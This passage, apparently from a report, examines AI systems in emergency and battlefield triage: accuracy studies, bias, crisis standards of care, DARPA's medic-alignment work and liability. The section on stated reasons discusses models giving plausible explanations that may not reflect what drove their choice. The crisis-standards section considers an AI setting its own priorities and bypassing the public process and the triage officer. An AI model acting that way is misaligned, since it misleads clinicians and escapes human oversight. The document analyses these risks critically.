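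Wong combined the two kinds of error into a harm index, which gives more weight to more harmful errors. It came to 13.7 per 100 patients for the system with retrieval, 19.5 for the nurses and 20.3 for the model alone. The ranking in such an index depends on the weights. Suppose system A misses two high-risk patients and raises ten false alarms, while system B misses four and raises none. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, both score 20. If it counts ten times as much, A scores 30 and B scores 40. A hospital with no free beds might reasonably choose weights that favour B.

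A study at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas gives stronger evidence. Alexander (2026) describes it in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, and Philip Jarrett and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. The researchers used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They then asked several language models which patient should go first. When the clinical information was neutral, the models did well above chance at choosing the patient who later got worse.

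Because the patients in each pair had looked equally sick, the models must have used something in the records beyond the obvious signs of urgency. This test is harder than an earlier one reported by Healthcare Dive, in which the two patients already differed in urgency and a language model picked the more urgent one 89 percent of the time, about as often as a physician. But choosing between two patients is still easier than ranking everyone in a full waiting room.

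AI judgments of chest pain have also been checked against what patients turned out to have. In *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from four Chinese hospitals to recognize acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. The model used only the patient's account and vital signs, without an electrocardiogram or blood tests. Among 16,428 past patients, it identified 95.3 percent of those who had the syndrome, compared with 91.0 percent for a panel of cardiologists given the same information.

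The model then ran in the hospitals' software for 512 new patients. It identified 96.7 percent of those with the syndrome and correctly ruled it out in 92.3 percent of the others. The treating doctors' final classification matched the model's in 89 percent of cases. The model may do worse elsewhere, because the new patients came from the same hospitals as the training records, and nearly a third of the patients in each set had the syndrome, about twice the usual share or more among people with chest pain. A randomized trial now under way should show whether patients benefit.

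### Good ranking and useful alarms

Ashour (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published up to the end of 2025. Only four were similar enough to combine, all on predicting critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. Their pooled area under the curve (AUC) was 0.874, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is the probability that the AI gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't.

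The four studies' results varied considerably, and Ashour estimates that a similar new study could find an AUC between 0.803 and 0.922. In four studies that compared AI directly with conventional triage, AI's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120. However, nurses' categories at the hospital in Rome also had a high AUC of 0.872, almost exactly the pooled figure for AI, though for different patients.

Ashour warns that a high AUC doesn't show that AI is better at the threshold a hospital would use. AUC measures how well a system ranks patients, but a nurse needs to know who should be seen now, so somebody must choose a score above which the system raises an alarm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and that risk scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. A system with an AUC of 0.874 then offers these choices:

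| Share of deteriorating patients caught | Patients caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 85 |
| 80% | 8 | 216 |
| 90% | 9 | 364 |

The AUC is the same in every row, but a department that can see 100 extra patients early could use only the first setting. Many of the studies also didn't report whether the predicted risks matched how often patients got worse. Without that information, a hospital can't calculate where to set the threshold.

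Ashour modelled the possible effect on 10,000 visits and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and no hospital has observed them. If they are right, the trade-off would be worthwhile in most departments.

Language models usually give a recommendation without a risk score, which hides how likely an emergency must be before the model recommends hospital. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find this threshold. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, then ask separately what the patient should do. They compare the answers over many cases to find the threshold that best explains the recommendations. If a model sends patients to hospital whenever its own estimate exceeds 10 percent, it acts as though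 a missed emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If the threshold is 67 percent, it acts as though an unnecessary visit were twice as bad as a missed emergency.

A model may undertriage because it underestimates the danger, in which case it needs better medical information. It may also estimate the danger correctly and still advise waiting because its threshold is wrong, which its developers may be able to change without teaching it any medicine.

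### A reasoning model and physicians

The best-known comparison with doctors concerns diagnosis. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians read the same text from the records and listed possible diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them.

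At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the two physicians. The gap was widest at this stage, when the records contained the least information. At admission, o1 reached 81.6 percent and the better physician 78.9 percent.

Fortune (2026) reports that the two physicians specialized in internal medicine, so emergency physicians might have done better. The two also worked only from text, without seeing or hearing the patient. The comparison probably understates what AI can do now, because o1 dates from 2024 and developers have since released much stronger models.

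In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro objects that the study tested second opinions on diagnosis rather than real-time decisions. Brodeur and colleagues themselves note that emergency departments often care more about which patients need treatment first and where to send them. The distinction matters because, in Gurvich and Van Mieghem's X-ray experiment, the algorithm that diagnosed patients before ranking them produced a worse queue.

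Another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments is closer to triage. They used teaching cases to test whether an early version of o1 listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. It typically named 92 percent of them from the first description of the patient, which was not significantly more than physicians or the older GPT-4 named. So the model's clear advantage in naming the most likely diagnosis may not carry over to spotting the dangerous ones.

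### Models released in 2026

Newer models do well when an emergency has distinctive signs. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote 50 descriptions of urinary and genital problems, half of which needed emergency care, and submitted each one three times. Overall accuracy was 89.1 percent. Four models recommended emergency care every time it was needed. Most errors involved the choice between a clinic appointment and staying at home.

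For 3 of the 25 emergencies, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recommend emergency care in at least one of three attempts, so asking each question only once could have missed the problem. Across all six models, urologists judged 3.1 percent of the answers dangerous, including some with unsafe advice on self-treatment.

Breathing problems proved harder. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 questions in July 2026. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. Both studies used written questions of the kind patients ask at home, so they provide only indirect evidence about hospital triage.

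The evidence that hearing from the patient helps GPT-5.2 judge urgency is weaker than it appears. Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, found that adding a conversation between nurse and patient to the recorded data cut undertriage by 79.7 percent. But another language model had written those conversations, and its instructions included the patient's correct Emergency Severity Index level and how a patient at that level should behave. For example, level 1 patients might be unconscious, and level 5 patients mainly wanted reassurance. GPT-5.2 may therefore have recovered an answer that the conversation already contained.

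### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives the public medical guidance, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion. The service undertriaged 52 percent of the emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

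That figure comes from just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four classic emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognizes textbook emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how the illness will develop.

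The hoarse man from the fire has that kind of problem. If language models tend to miss such patients, as START does, they will be least reliable in some of the cases where departing from the protocol would help most.

A replication suggests that the headline figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the standard version of each case. With the original prompt, these models undertriaged the emergency cases in 17 percent of responses. ChatGPT Health had undertriaged only one of the same four cases in their standard versions.

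Under the original prompt, the model had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when answering by letter and in all 25 when answering in its own words. Both Claude models were right every time in either format.

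Free text is not always better. When the six models answered patient-style versions of the original emergency cases in their own words, measured undertriage rose to 50 percent. In every answer scored as undertriage, the model had advised the patient to get care the same day, which counted as too slow on the scale. Many answers also depended on something the patient was supposed to check first, and a single-message test doesn't allow for follow-up.

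A triage system has to produce a category, so it can't avoid this problem by answering in prose. Its developers need to test it in the format the hospital will use and with the people who will use it. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a model gave accurate triage advice by itself but did much worse when members of the public supplied the information. Some people left out important facts or misread the model's answers.

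### Details that should not change the answer

Jarrett and colleagues first established that models could identify which of two patients would deteriorate. They then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again, running 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 percent.

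Such details may carry real information. If frequent visitors are less likely to be critically ill on any given visit, a good model should lower its estimate slightly, and it will sometimes be wrong about a frequent visitor who is in danger. But when the researchers compared two ways of stating the same idea, stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, a difference that no medical fact can justify. Clinicians often use stigmatizing language in their notes, and *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it skews the decisions of leading models.

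The evidence on race and sex is less consistent. In the Texas experiment, adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their estimate is too imprecise to be reassuring: it is compatible with an undertriage rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

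Other researchers did find bias. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined combinations of sex and race, which can reveal an effect that disappears when each is studied separately. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 details that can hint at a patient's background, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and reported discriminatory triage. So removing race from the record would not necessarily remove its influence. Bias also varied considerably between models in the Texas study, so a hospital can't rely on a test of someone else's system.

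Reassuring remarks from family or friends can also change an AI's recommendation. In the test of ChatGPT Health, some versions of a case mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. Where two adjacent levels were both acceptable, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Epocrates' summary reports nearly twelvefold odds of less urgent advice, but that figure covers changes in both directions. Nearly all of the changed answers remained medically acceptable.

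The effect was not significant in cases with a single correct triage level. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 16 versions of each of the two emergencies for which the patient reported only symptoms. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and the relatives' remarks seemed to contribute to its failure to do so in the rest. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every version.

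An accurate medical fact that is irrelevant to the danger can still mislead a model. ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a crisis helpline to people who report suicidal thoughts. For one such patient's case, it displayed the helpline in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal blood results, although blood tests don't measure suicide risk. Developers could prevent this error by having ordinary code trigger the message.

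### Whether stated reasons can be trusted

A paramedic who gets an unexpected tag will look at the reason given for it. In its explanations for the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health correctly identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then dismissed it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the hospital's account of the study, notes that the service often reassured patients after describing dangerous findings.

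Such an explanation is useful to a clinician, who can see the warning sign and reject the conclusion. But it doesn't establish why the model reached that conclusion, because different causes could produce the same text. The model may have misjudged how to weigh the carbon dioxide against the patient's speech, or it may have chosen the less urgent level for some other reason, such as the format of the question, and produced a plausible argument for it.

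The replication gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Given the same medical facts, the same models often chose a letter that disagreed with their written advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also cite their related work on activity inside small open models. Features that respond to medical content were active while the model processed the case but inactive when it chose a letter. These findings may not apply to the much larger models that hospitals are likely to use.

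Wang and colleagues' chest-pain model writes out its reasoning for doctors to check, but they warn that this reasoning can seem persuasive even when it is based on incomplete information. The doctors in their study rated its explanations 4.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to interpret, which doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct.

Changing the input is a better way to test what affected a system's decision than reading its explanation. If a system tags the hoarse man red and cites his voice, its developers can delete the word "hoarse" and run the case again. If the tag changes, his voice affected the decision. If it stays red, the explanation may be false, or his singed nostrils may have been enough without the hoarseness, so they should try deleting both findings. They can also add a detail that should not matter, as Jarrett and colleagues did. If the system moves him back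 to green because he is a "frequent visitor", it has a fault that might never appear in its written reasons.

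## Who may set priorities when care is rationed

If a language model raises the hoarse man's priority because his airway may be closing, it departs from START on a question of fact. If it raises his priority because he is a firefighter, or lowers it because he started the fire, it departs from START on how much he should count compared with other people. Good predictions can justify only the first kind of departure.

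### Departures about facts and about values

One way to distinguish these departures is to ask whether more medical information would settle the disagreement. A doctor can find out whether the man's airway is swelling by looking down his throat, but no medical examination will show whether firefighters should be treated before other people.

Most rationing decisions involve both facts and values. Suppose that two patients need the last ventilator and each will die without it, with these invented figures:

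| Patient | Chance of survival with ventilator | Further years if they survive | Expected survivors | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-year-old | 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 75-year-old | 60% | 10 | 0.60 | 6 |

Using the same medical figures from the table, a system that counts lives saved gives the ventilator to the 75-year-old, while one that counts years of life saved gives it to the 25-year-old. A better model would improve the estimates, but the hospital would still have to decide what to count. The Sacco method counts every survivor equally, which is a defensible moral choice, but a paramedic who sees only the resulting order would not know that anyone had made that choice.

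Values can also affect what looks like a prediction. Responders using SALT judge whether a casualty is likely to survive, but the protocol sets no time frame. A responder who considers survival until next year will tag more old and chronically ill people grey than one who considers only survival until tonight.

### Memorial Medical Center

In August 2005, floods after Hurricane Katrina cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans with more than 200 patients inside. *The Deadly Choices at Memorial* (2009), by the physician and journalist Sheri Fink, reconstructs what happened. The hospital's disaster plan gave no guidance on a complete power failure or on evacuating through flooded streets, so the doctors had to decide the order of evacuation themselves.

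Staff first agreed that newborns and adults in intensive care, along with pregnant women, should leave early, and that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should leave last. After the generators failed, they sorted the remaining patients into three groups. Those who could sit up or walk were to leave first, and the sickest patients and those with do-not-resuscitate orders were to leave last.

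A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to restart a patient's heart if it stops. It doesn't mean the patient is about to die or is willing to be rescued last. One of the doctors told Fink that he had assumed these patients had terminal or irreversible conditions and so had the least to lose. That reasoning combines a factual claim, which was uncertain for any given patient, with the view that people with less time left should wait.

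Searchers recovered 45 bodies from the hospital. Fink reports that staff had injected at least 17 patients with morphine, the sedative midazolam or both, on a day when helicopters and boats were finally evacuating the building. One of the dead was Emmett Everett, a paralysed man of 61 who weighed 380 pounds and had been alert that morning. Some staff said the drugs were meant to relieve suffering. The police arrested a doctor and two nurses in 2006, and a grand jury declined to indict the doctor in 2007.

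The staff at Memorial were experienced, knew their patients and had far more information than START uses. They had to choose an order because not everyone could leave at once. The case shows that better medical knowledge doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, although one hospital can't show how often improvised triage goes wrong. A few exhausted people decided who should wait, and the patients and families had no chance to object. An AI system that set its own priorities would raise the same problem, and it could apply those priorities in many hospitals at once.

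### How crisis standards are made and triggered

Crisis standards of care are meant to settle these choices before a disaster. The main American guidance comes from the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health. It published *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* in 2009, during an influenza pandemic, and a much longer report, *Crisis Standards of Care*, in 2012. Both reports recommend that states write and publish their rules in advance, with help from clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public. Public involvement matters because a committee of doctors has no special authority to decide, for example, whether to save the most lives or the most years of life.

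The reports describe three levels of care. In conventional care, a hospital works normally. In contingency care, it stretches its resources by postponing operations, moving patients elsewhere or substituting one drug for another, while keeping treatment close to the usual standard. In crisis care alone, it withholds treatment from people who would ordinarily receive it. Planners choose indicators to watch, such as the number of free ventilators, and set triggers for a decision. The state then formally declares that crisis standards apply, which can give clinicians some legal protection.

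Under New York's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), the treating doctor sends clinical data to a triage officer or committee that does not treat the patient. The officer uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, so the worst score is 24. Patients who score above 11 get the lowest priority for a ventilator, those who score 8 to 11 get intermediate priority, and those with lower scores who need a ventilator get the highest. If there are too few ventilators for the patients with the highest priority, the hospital chooses among them at random. Staff reassess each patient after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who is getting worse may lose the ventilator.

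Separating the roles lets the treating doctor keep advocating for the patient, while the triage officer compares patients without loyalty to any of them. Many plans also allow appeals, but often only against mistakes such as a miscalculated score. This limit is harsh on anyone who thinks the score itself is unfair, but broader appeals would mean arguing about moral principles at the bedside while other patients wait for treatment.

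An AI system could fit into this structure by estimating survival for the triage officer, or by pointing out that someone has entered the wrong laboratory result. These would be departures from protocol on matters of fact. If it gave nurses extra priority for treatment, it would bypass the public process, the triage officer and the appeal.

States don't always activate their plans for rationing care. New York did not activate its guidelines in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in New York City. Idaho did activate its standards statewide in September 2021. If a state waits too long, clinicians have to improvise, and so would an AI system that has instructions only for a declared crisis.

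### Disability complaints and the SOFA score

Public adoption doesn't make a rule fair. Under Alabama's 2010 plan, people with severe intellectual disabilities, advanced dementia or severe brain injuries might be considered poor candidates for ventilators. Disability groups complained to the US health department's Office for Civil Rights in March 2020, and similar complaints followed about other states. The office warned that hospitals must not deny care because of stereotypes about disability or judgments about a disabled person's quality of life. Alabama withdrew the provisions in April. Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah revised their plans later that year.

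An intellectual disability doesn't by itself make someone unlikely to survive pneumonia, so Alabama's exclusion worked as a judgment about whose life was worth saving, even though it looked like a medical criterion. The revised plans in Tennessee and Utah also protected people who bring their own ventilators to hospital. These patients had reason to fear that staff would give the machines to somebody else.

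SOFA can disadvantage disabled people without mentioning disability. It measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which awards up to 5 of its 15 points for speech. A fully conscious man who has never been able to speak gets only 1 of those 5, so his total is 11. SOFA converts this into 2 points for brain failure, although his brain function has not declined. A triage officer who subtracts those 2 points is correcting a factual error, and a well-informed AI system could do the same.

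*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality by Race* (Miller et al., 2021) examined about 112,000 intensive care stays and found that Black patients died less often than white patients with the same SOFA score. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana et al., 2021) also found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients. A hospital using the score to ration care would therefore give some Black patients too low a priority.

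Part of the explanation may be creatinine, a waste product that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Long-term kidney disease, which can keep creatinine high for years, is more common among Black Americans. Suppose a woman on regular dialysis has 4 points for her kidneys and 5 for her other organs. Her total of 9 gives her intermediate priority in New York, while a score of 5 would have given her the highest. If her kidney function is a poor predictor of whether she will survive this illness, the 4 points are misleading.

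The ethicist Shannon French argues in *War and Technology* that the kind of error matters as well as the number. French considers it unethical to deploy a triage system that makes fewer mistakes than human medics but consistently underestimates the survival chances of one race or gender. Dropping the SOFA organ-failure score might still make things worse if doctors' unaided estimates are more biased. A better first step would be to limit the points for long-standing conditions and check the revised score separately for each group.

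Greater accuracy can also conflict with fairness. Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested SOFA on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. SOFA scored 0.59 at predicting death and age alone scored 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained to predict survival would therefore rely heavily on age. The people who adopt the rules should decide whether a hospital may turn old people away on that basis, because the model's accuracy doesn't determine whether that is fair.

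### An AI that decides as a chosen medic would

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with disagreements about triage that no protocol has settled. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that developers usually test an algorithm against answers that people agree are right, but experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first. The programme therefore measures how a particular medic tends to decide, sets an AI to decide the same way, and tests whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI whose decisions match their own priorities.

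The measured tendencies are called decision-maker attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* describes a dataset of 62 written scenarios that test six of them:

| Attribute | Scenarios | A person high in it tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 21 | save the most people |
| Moral desert | 12 | favour patients who behaved well |
| Continuing care | 12 | stay with the current patient |
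| Risk aversion | 8 | avoid uncertain outcomes |
| Fairness | 6 | ignore status, group and past actions |
| Protocol focus | 3 | follow the rules without exceptions |

In one scenario, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when it learns that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for one patient. A model set to high continuing care should keep the robber on board, and one set to low continuing care should unload him and take the clerk.

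The researchers put a definition of the attribute in the model's instructions and described how someone high or low in it behaves. To make the answers steadier, they asked the model five times with the high description and five times with the low one. For a high target, each choice made under the high description counted as a vote for that option, and each choice made under the low description counted as a vote against it. The best model, Llama 2 13B, made the intended choice 83 percent of the time for high targets and 86 percent for low ones. Without any description, it had matched each kind of target about half the time.

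These scores show that a prompt can steer a model, but they are little evidence of whether it can copy a real medic, because the researchers wrote the options to be obviously high or low. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report in *DecisionFlow* that the dataset had frequent alignment errors, so they revised it and expanded it to 200 examples. On the new version, their best system made the right choice 90.5 percent of the time for high targets but only 68 percent for low ones.

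Protocol focus is the attribute most relevant to whether an AI follows the protocol or departs from it, but it has the least evidence. Several configurations scored 100 percent for high protocol focus, but that required right answers to only three scenarios. *ALIGN* tested each scenario with a high and a low target, so a score of 83.3 percent meant five right answers out of six. The programme also treats following the protocol as a personal trait, so an AI aligned with a strict medic would give the hoarse man START's green tag, while one aligned with a flexible medic might not.

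A later method, described in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, gives the language model less control over the choice. The model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to the target. Suppose a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 for moral desert and treating the other person first at 0.9. The system would treat the other person first for a medic whose own score is 0.8, but the thief first for a medic who scores 0.2, even though the patients are the same.

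### The trials with military medics

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 American military medical staff. The evaluation covered four attributes:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone favours patients from their own military unit.
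- **Personal safety:** how far someone protects themselves when triage becomes dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how readily someone leaves a current patient to look for others.

The attributes no longer included protocol focus. Each participant first made decisions that revealed their own attributes. They then saw decisions by an AI set to resemble them, an AI set to differ from them, and a baseline AI with neither setting, and rated their trust in each.

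When participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned AI 85 percent of the time. Kitware gives the same figure as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60 percent. Yet the correlation between alignment and trust was only 0.22 when the AI matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Squaring these correlations shows that alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

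The two results are compatible. Some people give high ratings to everything and others give none, which weakens a correlation across participants, whereas in a forced choice each person compares two systems. But a forced choice between two AIs can't show that medics would delegate to either one if they could keep the decision themselves, or that they would prefer the aligned AI to a human colleague.

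British scientists ran a similar trial in October 2025 at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from the UK's defence research laboratory (Dstl), says that researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop exercises and then in virtual reality. The attributes included merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life a patient could expect. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to that medic, learning only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing this keeps prejudice about AI out of the answers, but it also means the trial can't show whether medics would delegate to something they knew was an AI. Dstl had published no results when it announced the trial in March 2026.

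### Whether willingness to delegate is enough

A medic may be willing to delegate to an AI because it makes the same mistakes as the medic. The doctors at Memorial would probably have trusted a system that evacuated patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last, since they had chosen that rule themselves.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that someone deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh its accuracy and available actions as well as its values. Suppose a medic faces 100 triage decisions, of which 90 depend on facts and 10 on values. An aligned AI gets 80 percent of the factual decisions right and makes all 10 value choices as the medic would, for a total of 82. An unaligned AI gets 90 percent of the factual decisions right and agrees with the medic on 5 value choices, for a total of 86. The unaligned AI is better by the medic's standards, although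 the medic might well trust it less after seeing a few choices that felt wrong.

Copying one person's values also leaves out everyone else who has a stake in them. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a quality-of-life attribute. A medic who scores high on it favours patients who will recover good function, while one who scores low may give priority to people with severe impairments. A civilian hospital in the United States that set its AI to the high end would risk the same objection that Alabama faced. Cohn and colleagues also estimate that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 test decisions from each person for each scenario. They used fewer and estimated the rest statistically, so the AI may not copy the medic closely.

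Using some of the measured attributes to set priorities conflicts with the law of war. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) provides that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It applies to wounded and sick members of armed forces, including the enemy's, and forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes these conventions, also states that medical reasons, not nationality, determine priority. An AI set to favour its own unit would break this rule whenever it treated a comrade before a stranger in more urgent need. An AI that put a less seriously wounded soldier first because he had behaved better would also break it.

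A tie is the harder case. In *Battlefield Triage*, Bobier and Hurst (2024) imagine a physician who has time to stabilize only one of two soldiers with similar abdominal wounds, a compatriot and an enemy. Critics of partiality argue that all patients are morally equal, while its defenders compare soldiers' duties to comrades with parents' duties to their children. Bobier and Hurst argue that neither choice is blameless, but that group solidarity gives the physician a reason to treat the compatriot. The philosopher Michael Gross, whom they cite, would sometimes allow this even if the enemy were more seriously wounded, which is much harder to reconcile with Article 12. Even in a tie, nationality is not a medical reason, and the physician could toss a coin instead.

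DARPA has responded to such worries in print by saying that the programme studies decisions with no agreed right answer, so it can't mark an AI against one. Instead, it compares the AI's decisions with the range of decisions made by trusted medics. The method comes from medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about the edge of an organ, and an algorithm passes if the edge it draws falls within the experts' range. One part of the programme supplies legal, moral and ethical expertise and helps to develop military policy. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) presents the importance of shared morals as an open question, and says the aim is an AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". Measuring how far medics favour their own unit doesn't commit anyone to building an AI that does the same.

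This is a reasonable answer for an attribute such as search or stay, because good medics can disagree about when to leave one casualty and look for others, and no law settles the matter. It works less well for affiliation, where the Geneva rule already settles most cases. The comparison with imaging is also weaker than it looks. Radiologists' drawings of an organ tend to cluster around its real edge, even when they can't see it clearly. But if most medics in a unit favour their comrades, an AI that does the same falls within their range, and the test can't detect that they are all breaking the rule.

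A health department could also set the target to the priorities in its published crisis standards, rather than to those of an individual medic. It could set affiliation and moral desert to zero and use the same scenarios to check whether the AI follows the standards.

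## Who is liable when AI follows or departs from a protocol

A paramedic using START is generally less likely to be sued for following the protocol than for departing from it, even when a departure would help the patient. This is less true for a hospital or a software developer. These are predictions, because case law is scarce. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, report that no US court had yet directly addressed liability for medical AI, so they reason from general principles.

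### The standard of care

A patient who sues for negligence in the United States must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The patient must prove that each of these is more likely true than not. Clinicians breach their duty if they fall below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent clinician in the same field would do with the resources available. A crew with four ambulances and thirty casualties therefore doesn't have to give each casualty the care that a single patient would get on a quiet night.

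A protocol is evidence of the standard of care, but it rarely settles whether a defendant met that standard. One side's expert can tell the jury that competent paramedics follow START, and the other side's expert can reply that a competent paramedic would have noticed the patient's hoarse voice. Courts give a lot of weight to what clinicians actually do, so START's popularity helps a defendant who followed it, even though START misses many critically injured patients.

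Standing orders have more force. Paramedics work under a medical director, a physician whose standing orders set out what they may do without calling a doctor. A paramedic who departs from those orders without permission may lose her certification even if the patient recovers. She can usually call a doctor for permission, which is slow but legally safe.

Many states also protect ambulance crews from lawsuits over ordinary mistakes. In California, a paramedic at the scene of an emergency is liable only for gross negligence or for acting in bad faith. Another California provision protects paramedics who carefully follow a doctor's or nurse's instructions. An AI is neither a doctor nor a nurse, so a paramedic who follows its advice against standing orders probably can't rely on that provision.

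### Why standard advice is safer to follow

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, set out eight scenarios for a physician who receives advice from an AI. Their later chapter illustrates them with a migraine patient. One drug is the standard treatment. The other might work better, but doctors discourage its use for migraine because of its side effects. The AI recommends one of the drugs, rightly or wrongly, and the physician follows or rejects the advice. The patient comes to harm in four of the eight scenarios:

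| AI recommends | Its advice is | Physician | Drug given | Physician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | right | rejects it | nonstandard | yes |
| Standard drug | wrong | follows it | standard | no |
| Nonstandard drug | right | rejects it | standard | no |
| Nonstandard drug | wrong | follows it | nonstandard | yes |

Liability depends only on which drug the physician gave, whatever the AI advised. Physicians therefore have a legal reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If START is the standard, a paramedic would probably be liable for accepting an AI's mistaken advice to downgrade a red patient, but probably not for ignoring its correct warning about the hoarse man.

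This can reward the worse policy. Suppose that of 1,000 unusual patients, 20 die if the crew follows the protocol and 10 die if it accepts the AI's departures. If families win compensation for 5 percent of the deaths under the protocol and 20 percent of those after a departure, the service pays once in the first case and twice in the second, even though half as many patients die. Departing would reduce payouts only if families won compensation for fewer than 10 percent of the deaths that followed a departure.

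Price, Gerke and Cohen expect the standard of care to change as clinicians come to rely on AI. Many courts protect a physician whose practice a respectable minority of the profession accepts. Once enough clinicians follow an AI's nonstandard advice, this doctrine would protect others who do the same, while still protecting those who keep to the older practice. Following the AI may therefore become legally safe long before ignoring it becomes legally risky. Following nonstandard advice was not yet safe in October 2025, when Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest use of AI was still as "a confirmatory tool".

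### Four possible outcomes

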